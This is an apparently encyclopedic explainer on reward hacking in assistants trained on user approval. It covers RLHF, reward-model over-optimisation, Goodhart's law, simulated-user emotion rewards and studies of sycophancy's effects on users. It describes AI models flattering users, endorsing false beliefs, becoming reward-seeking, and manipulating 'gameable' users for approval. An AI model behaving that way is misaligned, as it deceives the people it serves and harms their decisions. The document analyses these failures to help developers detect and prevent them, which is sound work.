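# Reward hacking in AI assistants trained on user approval

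## How an assistant is trained on user approval

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue the text it receives. Its developer then trains it further, largely by rewarding some answers over others. For most requests, no program can check whether an answer is good, so developers base the reward on people's reactions, either a paid worker's preference or, increasingly, a user's thumbs-up, heart or rating. An approval signal is any measurement that a developer takes as a sign that a user liked an answer. Developers use it as a proxy for user benefit, which is whether the answer served the user on reflection and over time.

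The approval signal is therefore a proxy, a quantity that the developer measures and optimises in place of what they actually want. Optimising a proxy strongly tends to produce behaviour that raises it without serving its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, writes r* for the true objective and r̃ for the measured reward, and calls the difference between them the proxy gap. It defines reward hacking as occurring when training shifts probability towards answers that maximise r̃ while r* gets worse. Other papers use "specification gaming" or "reward gaming" for much the same thing.

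The most familiar case of reward hacking in assistants trained on user approval is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower definition that is easier to measure: endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

### One answer through the loop

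Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a plan to leave a salaried job and open a coffee kiosk in a village of 800 people. Rent is $6,000 a month, and each cup earns $2 after ingredients. The plan is clearly bad, because the kiosk would have to sell 3,000 cups a month, or 100 a day, just to cover the rent.

Formally, the assistant is a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability for a given conversation. Suppose it starts with a 20% chance of writing an enthusiastic answer that praises the user's courage and skips the arithmetic, and an 80% chance of writing a critical answer that does the arithmetic and advises against signing the lease. It writes one of the two, and the user clicks thumbs-up, clicks thumbs-down or does nothing.

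Training needs a score for a great many new answers that no user has ever seen. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a second model that predicts from past feedback the score an answer would get. With single clicks as data, the reward model can simply estimate the probability of a click. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with heart reactions at Meta. Where people have compared pairs of answers, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference in their scores:

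P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores one point higher should then win about 73% of comparisons.

The last step is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this step for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with its reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, whether users like the response, and other qualities, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI, its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic because a set of changes, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the primary reward signal.

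With nothing to hold it back, this step would pile all the probability onto whichever answer scored highest. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence behind the name measures how far two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Shapira and colleagues write the objective as

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

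Here β is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly training pushes towards answers with high reward. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results to sum to one. If the enthusiastic answer about the kiosk scores one point more than the critical one, a β of 1 raises its probability from 20% to 40%, and a β of 3 raises it to 83%, even though the plan is as bad as before.

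A developer can also apply optimization pressure without training the assistant. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant drafts N answers and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger N means more pressure.

### Paid annotators and users

The standard loop relied on paid annotators. To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They gave the contractors written instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt. The researchers also chose a proxy when they wrote the instructions. Annotators put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the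 researchers describe as the qualities they really cared about.

An annotator who reads the kiosk plan has no savings at stake, has been told to care about truth, and has time to do the division. But the annotator did not write the question and may not know whether the user wanted a verdict on the plan or only help with the wording of a loan application. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers could only guess what users wanted.

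*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why companies are drawn to user feedback: it is free, it fits their commercial interest in satisfied users, and it could lead to answers that suit each person. However, no one has screened or instructed the users. They also usually react to a single answer without seeing an alternative, so the data don't directly compare an enthusiastic answer with a critical one.

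Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from the feedback that users type into ordinary conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' complaints to improve a model helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation was at fault. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them with and without simulated user feedback. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without it, while a large model fixed 96% with feedback and 86% without. When a language model then compared the two revisions, it often failed to prefer the one that had fixed the error.

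The gains were similar in size on complaints from real conversations (89% against 70% for the large model), but there the automatic check for a successful fix agreed only weakly with a human annotator. The results on planted errors are stronger evidence, and they show that a user's correction can contain information the model would not find on its own, as when the kiosk's would-be owner replies that forty tourist coaches stop in the village every day. They show much less about a bare thumbs-up, which conveys only approval.

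### Three gaps between the score and the benefit

The reward model's score measures user benefit only indirectly. It predicts a click, which is meant to reflect the user's mood, which in turn is meant to reflect a benefit to the user. Each step can fail, and fixing one may not fix the next.

The reward model can be wrong about whether a user will click thumbs-up. InstructGPT's reward models predicted which answer annotators preferred about 72% of the time for annotators whose data they had trained on, and about 70% for others. That is respectable, since the annotators agreed with one another only 73% of the time, but training an assistant to get high scores also favors answers that the reward model scores too highly. For example, the reward model may have learned that liked answers often open with "What a great idea", and predict a thumbs-up for a kiosk answer that this particular user would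 have found glib.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising a policy heavily against a learned reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Then they optimised a policy against the proxy models and scored it with both. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This later stage is called over-optimisation. In this set-up, adding a KL penalty had a similar effect to stopping the training earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

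Even a reward model that predicted every click perfectly would be an unreliable measure of whether users were pleased with the advice, because people also click for other reasons and most pleased people do not click. The kiosk user might reward the enthusiastic answer for its tidy cost table while doubting all of its encouragement. Some users also give feedback to steer the model. Liu and colleagues found that in conversations from a site where people test models, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model past its safety rules, and users gave the praise to encourage it to continue. In a second collection, closer to everyday use, the prompts that led to praise were the best written. The same kind of remark can therefore mean different things on different products.

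Even a perfect measure of the user's mood would not show whether the answer helped them. A user may be pleased this evening by an enthusiastic answer about a lease that starts losing money in the spring. Williams and colleagues list three reasons people approve of what harms them: they like to have their views confirmed, they react before the consequences arrive, and they cannot see everything the assistant did or left out. They call a user "gameable" if an assistant can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means.

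*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, found that interactions with moderate or severe potential to disempower users in ways they would regret had thumbs-up rates above the baseline. The study leaves open whether this is because short-term preferences are a poor guide to users' interests or because people have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Interactions with this potential also did not necessarily harm the user. Still, training on those ratings would reward these conversations slightly more than the rest.

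### Two senses of "overfitting"

People often describe a flattering assistant as "overfitted" to its users. The word covers two troubles with different cures.

In statistics, a model overfits when it fits the noise in a limited sample. It then does well on its training data but badly on fresh data from the same source, and more data helps. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, each answer appeared so often that their reward model overfit in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

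Over-optimisation can occur with no such symptom. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite the right measure. Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes this measurement problem from a generalisation problem. The assistant that praises kiosk plans will earn a thumbs-up from new users as reliably as from old ones. A million more clicks from such users would only give a more precise estimate of how much people enjoy hearing their plans praised.

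More clicks can improve the prediction of clicks, but to learn whether the assistant benefits users, the developer has to measure something else, for instance by asking the user six months later how the kiosk is doing. Gao and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict this, because over-optimisation shrank when the reward model had more data. But the gold model's labels were the truth by definition in that experiment, so the only possible gap was between the reward model and the labels, and a larger sample narrows that gap. The researchers name the mismatch between labels and what people actually intend as a separate source of over-optimisation, which their set-up leaves out.

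### Goodhart's law

The general principle is older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for control. The popular version runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this comes about:

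- Selection on noise (regressional): whoever picks the highest value of an imperfect measure also picks the largest errors in it. Of sixteen drafts about the kiosk, the one with the top score probably owes part of that score to a fluke of the reward model.
- Extreme values (extremal): pressure pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A warm opening sentence went with good answers in past data, and the assistant ends up writing four paragraphs of warmth, a kind of answer that no user had ever rated.
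- Wrong causal assumption (causal): acting on the proxy does not move the goal, because the two were linked only through something else. Careful answers run long because they contain the rent calculation, and training for length produces long answers without the calculation.
- Gaming (adversarial): an agent with other aims manipulates the measure. An assistant whose reward is the user's inferred mood coaxes a cheerful message out of the user before it mentions the rent.

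Noise by itself slows progress but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in reward times Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, expected quality rises half as much as the reward and never falls. In their experiments quality did fall, which they attribute mainly to extreme values. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that failures at the extremes involve a sharp change in behaviour and are harder to anticipate. The experiments did not cover gaming, because Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for it. They cautioned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

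The effect of over-optimising a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. The paper proves that long-tailed discrepancies between measure and goal favour the strong version. On this analysis, a reward model that is slightly wrong about most answers is less dangerous than one that is nearly always right but occasionally gives a terrible answer a very high score.

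### The decisions, in order

The person responsible for such an assistant has to settle the following, roughly in this sequence, since each choice limits the ones after it.

1. Which approval signal to use, and what it measures on this particular product. A heart under the kiosk answer may express delight, thanks or a goodbye.
2. What training on that signal will amplify. The time to find out is before training, while the starting model still writes both enthusiastic and critical answers and the developer can compare their scores.
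3. How much optimisation pressure to allow: the weight of approval beside the rewards for correctness and safety, the size of the KL penalty, and the point at which to stop.
4. How to look for harm to a small group. If one user in fifty is gameable, an average over all users will barely move.
5. Which offline evaluations, meaning tests on prepared or simulated conversations, the model must pass before real users see it. They need to include bad plans, with a record of what is wrong with each.
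6. How to interpret an improved score. The assistant may have become a better judge of business plans or may have learned one trick. It may also have become reward-seeking, which means that its behaviour follows its beliefs about what the grader will score highly, whatever the task.
7. Whether to release, and what would reverse the release. An A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two or more versions, usually counts approval all over again, so someone has to decide beforehand what other evidence could block a version that users prefer.

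## Choosing an approval signal and checking what it measures

A developer can choose from at least seven approval signals. They come from different people at different moments, and all of them reflect things besides the quality of the answer.

| Signal | Who gives it, and when | How often | What moves it besides quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A user who chooses to click, usually right after one answer | Rarely | Strong feelings, agreement with the user's view, clicking habits |
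| Emoji reaction | A user, right after one answer | Rarely | Thanks, affection, a joke, a goodbye |
| Side-by-side choice | An annotator, or a user who sees two answers | Whenever the developer asks | Length, layout, the annotator's guidelines, fatigue |
| Satisfaction survey | Users who agree to reply, at the end of a chat or days later | For a small sample | The wording of the question, who bothers to reply |
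| Mood inferred from the next message | A program that reads the user's reply | Whenever the user writes back | Politeness, sarcasm, whether the news was good |
| Emotion score from a simulated user | A language model playing a user, after each answer | As often as the developer can pay for | The simulator's idea of what pleases people |
| Return visit | The user, hours or weeks later | For every user | Habit, notifications, loneliness, lack of an alternative |

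Each thumb or heart rates a single answer, so a thumbs-up from a generous user with an easy question looks the same in the data as one from a stern user with a hard question. A side-by-side choice avoids this problem because one person compares two answers to the same question. But Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that people making these choices tend to prefer the answer that matches the user's views, so this signal can still reward flattery.

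Inferring mood from the next message covers users who would never click, but it adds more guesswork. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that sarcasm can reverse a text's apparent sentiment and that politeness can hide a negative reaction. Even a correct reading of the mood can mislead, because a user may reply "oh, ok" after learning that the kiosk must sell 100 cups a day, but "amazing, thank you!!" after hearing that the plan is brave.

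Return visits are an ambiguous sign of approval. A return visit takes the user some time, so it looks like stronger evidence than a click, but people also come back because the last answer failed, and a user whose problem is solved may have no reason to return. OpenAI counts return rates among its measures of success, and Han and colleagues at Meta studied which reactions were associated with users coming back.

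### Emotion scores from simulated users

Real users are slow to react, and experimenting on them can do harm, so a language model can play the user instead. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this at Tencent in *RLVER* to train an assistant on what they call "verifiable emotion rewards".

Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every answer, the simulator reasons about how the character would feel, revises an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the character's next message. The conversation ends after at most ten turns, or earlier if the score drops to zero or the character reaches its emotional goal. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so an assistant that leaves the character at 80 receives 0.8, whatever it advised the character to do.

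"Verifiable" here means that the simulator derives the score through explicit steps that a researcher can read, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only a number. The researchers cite evidence that the scores correlate strongly with established psychological questionnaires and with ratings of empathy. This evidence supports using the score to measure empathy, but it doesn't show whether a real person would be better off a month later.

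The training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Mathematical ability hardly changed (77.8 before, 76.6 after). However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the result shows that the assistant learned to please DeepSeek-V3 in that role and is weaker evidence that it would please people.

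The assistant also came to praise the user and express empathy far more often, while advice stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (offering solutions) to +5 (offering empathy), it moved from the solution end to +4.08. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from shallow problem-solving to genuine empathy, and describe advice as a low-effort shortcut that the reward discouraged. The same data could also mean that the simulator's score rises more after validation than after advice, and that the assistant learned to give it validation.

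Some of their evidence supports the more charitable interpretation. A language model judge rated the trained assistants above the original on five skills, including the quality of their concrete suggestions, and the assistants did not earn their scores by writing longer answers. During training, the researchers also gave the assistant the goal of improving a friend's mood or growing closer to them, so it behaved as they had asked. A developer who wants an assistant to judge business plans would need to train it on a different score.

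Making the simulated user harder to please is not a reliable remedy. The researchers also trained with a more reserved simulator, which accepted 33% of the assistant's strategies instead of 52%. The resulting assistant scored 66.4 on the ordinary test, compared with 79.2 for the one trained with the easier simulator. It also did worse when tested with the reserved simulator, scoring 44.7 compared with 59.6. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak assistant too little feedback to learn from.

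### The case for trusting users

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before discounting users' approval, because they would have to rely on someone else's judgement instead. An annotator can only guess what the kiosk's would-be owner wanted, doesn't know about the inheritance that would cover two years' rent, and follows the company's guidelines, which the user never chose. Annotators are also not a neutral sample of humanity. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a finding that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

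There is also a moral objection that adults are entitled to take risks and to want encouragement, so a company is being paternalistic if it trains its assistant to withhold encouragement because its staff think they know better. Some users recognize the flattery and value it anyway. One person interviewed for TechRadar's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'* knew that a chatbot was only confirming his belief that he was underpaid, and found it therapeutic. Another used Claude for help with grief and exam revision in the weeks after her father died. For someone in that position, feeling better may be most of the benefit, and a thumbs-up would record it fairly well.

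*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best experimental support for trusting users. In a study of 1,500 participants across 30 decision tasks, sycophantic advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them and offered more considerations on their side. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. Most experts in an accompanying survey had expected sycophantic advice to strengthen people's initial leanings. Participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, which suggests that training on their approval need not produce it.

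These arguments count against replacing the user's judgement with an annotator's. They defend the thumbs-up less well, because a click made within seconds captures little of what the user knows and wants. A developer who takes the charge of paternalism seriously can still distrust the click and ask the same user again once they know more, because asking again does not override the user.

### Evidence that approval and benefit part

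Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), measured both which AI responses people liked and how those responses affected them. They first tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families, endorsed something a user had done or proposed to do. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it "48% more". Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study, argues that such figures are percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The study's chart supports this, because it labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline.

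The models also endorsed conduct that people condemned. They sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. They endorsed the act 47% of the time on 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are dated, but the findings from the experiments on people should stay relevant for longer.

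In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the Reddit community had blamed them, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In a third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance.

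After the live conversations, participants who had talked to the endorsing model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for conviction and 21% to 28% for repair. In an exploratory analysis of what participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

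Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the endorsing model 6% to 9% more. In the live conversations, they also said they were 13% more likely to return with a similar question. Quality ratings, trust surveys and counts of return visits would probably all have favoured the endorsing model, so a developer can't rely on one of them to reveal a fault in another.

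Unwillingness to apologise is not always harmful. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have owed no apology. But the researchers assigned participants to the two models at random, so both groups should have been in the right about equally often. The difference in conviction therefore came from how the models responded, not from the facts of the quarrels.

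A more serious limit is that the experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, leaving out neutral replies because participants often took them as endorsement. The experiments therefore do not show that people prefer flattery to a tactful answer that presents both sides. All the participants were based in the United States, and the experiments measured their intentions to apologise and to return but did not follow up on what they did.

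Users' awareness of flattery does not seem to correct their ratings. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair". *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A survey that asks whether the assistant was fair could therefore also reward agreement.

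A developer who asks users only whether they enjoyed a conversation may choose a different assistant from one who asks whether they learned from it. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default settings. People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explored their own thinking in more depth. The default model performed much like the validating one. The experiment covered only one topic and one conversation per person, and people who feel they have learned more may not make better decisions.

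Users also struggle to notice plain errors. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 participants difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and let them decline to answer. With access to the advice, people were correct about a third as often as without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made them rely on the advice less and answer more accurately. Users can't mark down errors they don't detect, so their approval is least informative on the questions where they most need help.

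Schwardmann's results only partly conflict with these. Advice can lean towards the user and still contain enough information to change their mind, and a comparison between endorsement and criticism would not reveal that. The results do conflict on what users prefer. People may want agreement more about how they treated a friend or partner than about the varied decisions in Schwardmann's tasks, which could explain the difference. If so, the same thumbs-up button could be a good signal for some conversations on a product and a bad one for others.

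### Bias that raters share

Feedback may also depend on the rater's mood, attention and self-control at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call these the rater's state and propose a framework for auditing its effect on preference data from paid annotators. A "rater state shift" is a sustained, systematic change in that state during the work, for example after weeks of labelling disturbing material. It becomes a "rater state confound" when the recorded preference reflects the state instead of a stable judgement of the answers. "Correlated rater state bias" arises when many raters share the confound because they work under the same conditions.

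A Bradley-Terry model can account for the rater's state s by replacing the score r(A) with r(A | s). The reward model isn't given s, so it learns from preference probabilities averaged over the states raters were in when they worked. If the effects of different states cancel out, they act as noise, and more labels help. If a common state consistently shifts preferences in one direction, the average shifts too.

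Suppose annotators compare a soothing answer with a practical one. Rested annotators split evenly, while strained annotators choose the soothing answer 80% of the time. If each group provides half the labels, annotators will choose the soothing answer in 65% of comparisons, however many labels the company collects.

Agreement between raters does not reveal the problem and can hide it. Two rested annotators who judge this pair independently agree 50% of the time, while two strained ones agree 68% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A company that keeps the annotators who agree with each other most would keep the strained ones.

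Correlation between raters also makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. By a standard formula, n labels with a correlation of ρ between each pair are as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 labels are as informative as about 99 independent ones.

This is still a hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is less direct evidence about people who rank answers. They propose five testable predictions and a pilot study. Outsiders can rarely test the idea on existing datasets, which usually lack records of workload, breaks and what the person had read beforehand. A company that employs annotators can keep these records, and can show the same person the same pair of answers at the start and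 end of a shift. Users' ratings may also reflect a shared mood, such as loneliness on a companion app where most people write late at night when they feel lonely.

### How a good average can hide a bad incentive

An approval signal can look excellent over all conversations and still reward the wrong behaviour in some of them. Suppose a developer examines 1,000 chats. In 900 routine ones, right answers get 80% approval and wrong ones get 20%. In the other 100, the user is mistaken about something, and the assistant gets 40% approval when it corrects the mistake and 60% when it agrees. Half the answers in each group are right.

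| Kind of chat | Approval of right answers | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 900 routine chats | 360 of 450 (80%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| 100 chats with a mistaken user | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| All 1,000 chats | 380 of 500 (76%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |

The signal looks very good on the bottom row. Right answers receive more than three times as much approval as wrong ones. The correlation between being right and being approved is 0.52, but it is −0.2 in the chats with a mistaken user.

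An assistant that was always right would get 760 approvals per 1,000 chats. One that was right in the routine chats but agreed with every mistaken user would get 780, so training on approval leads to the second behavior if the assistant can tell the two kinds of chat apart. Greater ability makes the problem worse here, because an assistant too weak to notice that the user is mistaken would do best by trying to be right in every chat.

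The usual measurements, approval and overall accuracy, would not reveal the problem. Approval rises from 50% to 78% and overall accuracy from 50% to 90%, but accuracy in the 100 chats with a mistaken user falls from 50% to zero.

### Checking a signal before training on it

The example suggests a procedure.

1. Sort past conversations into kinds before looking at the approval data. The kinds should separate cases where the user is right, mistaken or undecided, and cases where the user wants a fact, a verdict or comfort.
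2. Within each kind, have people judge the answers without seeing how users reacted. For the kiosk plan, they would check whether the answer did the rent calculation and drew the right conclusion.
3. Compare the approval of good and bad answers separately for each kind. A negative difference means that training on the signal will reward bad answers there, whatever the overall average.
4. Collect extra examples of the rare kinds. With only 50 corrections and 50 agreements, a gap of 20 points is about two standard errors, so chance could plausibly produce it. With 400 of each, it is nearly six.
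5. Ask a sample of users again later, and check whether the answers they approved of at the time are the ones they still value.

Conversations with lasting consequences are common enough to justify a separate category. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or psychological counselling, and 17.8% of that group said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner.

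For the last step, the developer can collect two kinds of rating. For a delayed rating, the developer repeats the original question after the user's first mood has passed. For a hindsight rating, the developer asks once the user knows how things turned out, for instance after the kiosk's first winter. The TechRadar interviews suggest that even the delay can matter. Every interviewee who had relied heavily on a chatbot during a hard period later found its validation hollow or exaggerated. One woman changed her mind when she pasted in a conversation and the chatbot mistakenly took her boss's side. These are a few people's recollections, but training on their early clicks would have produced a very different assistant from training on their later opinions.

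Later ratings are also flawed. Few users reply months afterwards, and those who do may be unusually pleased or unusually angry. Luck also affects outcomes, so bad plans sometimes work and good ones sometimes fail. The advice can also bias the later rating. If the assistant persuaded a user that a quarrel was entirely a friend's fault, the user may still believe it a year later and rate the advice highly. It therefore helps to ask about events as well as opinions, such as whether the two are on speaking terms, whether the user signed the lease, or how many cups the kiosk sells a day. Someone who did not take part in the conversation can then judge whether the advice was sound given what the user had told the assistant at the time.

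## Predicting which behaviours training will amplify

A developer can predict which way training will push the assistant, and roughly how far, from how the reward differs between two kinds of answer and how often the starting model writes each. Shapira and colleagues give the mathematics for an idealised training loop, in which the reward is fixed and training finds the best policy exactly, so real training will follow their results only approximately.

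### From rewards to behaviour

Take a conversation in which the user has stated a false belief. Let g equal 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of g is the share of endorsing answers. Since the optimal policy weights each answer by e^(βr), the new share of endorsing answers is the starting model's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z, the average weight over all its answers. Subtracting the old share gives

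change in share = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights. The derivation works for any behaviour that someone can score, so g could count compliments or exclamation marks. Training will increase any behaviour that correlates with a high weight, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the behaviour's starting share and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. Suppose 30% of the starting answers endorse the belief and each earns 0.5 more reward than a correction. At a β of 1, with a correction's weight set to 1, an endorsement has a weight of 1.65 and Z is 1.19. The share of endorsements then rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 11 percentage points, to 41%. The share reaches 76% at a β of 4 and 98% at a β of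 10.

Under weak pressure the formula simplifies, because e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr. The change is then roughly β × p(1 − p) × the difference in mean reward between the two groups, so the developer can learn its direction just by comparing two averages. In the example, this shortcut gives 10.5 points at a β of 1, close to the exact answer, but an impossible 105 points at a β of 10.

A model that almost never endorses the belief changes little at first because the factor p(1 − p) is small when p is near zero. The factor is 0.21 when the starting share is 30%, but only 0.001 when the share is 0.1%. The table keeps the reward gap at 0.5 and varies the starting share.

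| Starting share | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.73% | 13% | 96% |

If endorsements are rare at the start, the shift towards them takes longer but still happens, because each unit of β multiplies the odds of an endorsement by 1.65, whatever the starting share. The forum post *Physics of RL* describes a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning could be made rarer at the start and still dominate after training, if the training was diverse enough. The post offers this as a hypothesis about real models.

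### When strong pressure reverses the direction

Comparing average rewards can give the wrong answer when β is large, because the weights grow exponentially and a few very high rewards come to dominate m₁ or m₀. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample. In a version of it, every correction gets a reward of 1, while 99 in 100 endorsing answers get 0 and the other, which is unusually charming, gets 3. Corrections get a much higher average reward, and at a β of 1 training cuts the share of endorsements from 30% to 16%. At a β of 4 the share is 93%, nearly all of it the charming answer. A trial run at low β would have suggested to a developer that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

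Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule:

change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is an answer's reward quantile, the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than it. Since U depends only on rank, a reward gap of 0.005 has the same effect as a gap of 0.5. If every endorsing answer outranks every correction, the chosen answer endorses the belief whenever at least one of the N drafts does. If 30% of the starting model's answers endorse the belief, this happens 51% of the time with two drafts, 76% with four and 99.7% with sixteen.

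### How comparisons put the gap into the reward model

People often prefer answers that agree with the user, and a reward model trained on their choices learns that preference. Only comparisons between an answer that endorses the user's false belief and one that corrects it can create a reward gap between the two groups. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap equals the average log-odds that the endorsing answer wins such a comparison. A mild bias, with people choosing the endorsing answer 62% of the time, is enough to produce a gap of 0.5. With that gap, training at a β of 10 produces an assistant that endorses the false belief in 98% of its answers.

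However, endorsing answers can win most comparisons without creating a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so weak pressure would reduce endorsement. A developer who looked only at the win rate would predict an increase. The equality also assumes that people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, the learned gap can have the opposite sign to the bias in the comparisons, unless that bias is large relative to the model's errors.

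The bias is towards whatever the current user believes, so collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute does not cancel it. The reward model can learn to favour agreement with both sides. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because a rater who holds the misconception in the prompt will naturally choose the answer that repeats it. If they are right, thumbs-up data is especially prone to the bias, because the rater is always the person who wrote the prompt.

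### Tests on public reward models

The same researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user adds a mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. The researchers scored all 128 with three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The answers written to support the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar across all three model sizes.

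The more important test was whether this gap predicts behaviour. The researchers split the prompts by whether the gap was positive, then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model from the one that wrote the scored answers. As N grew, the model became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. After reinforcement learning, that model was also more sycophantic than before.

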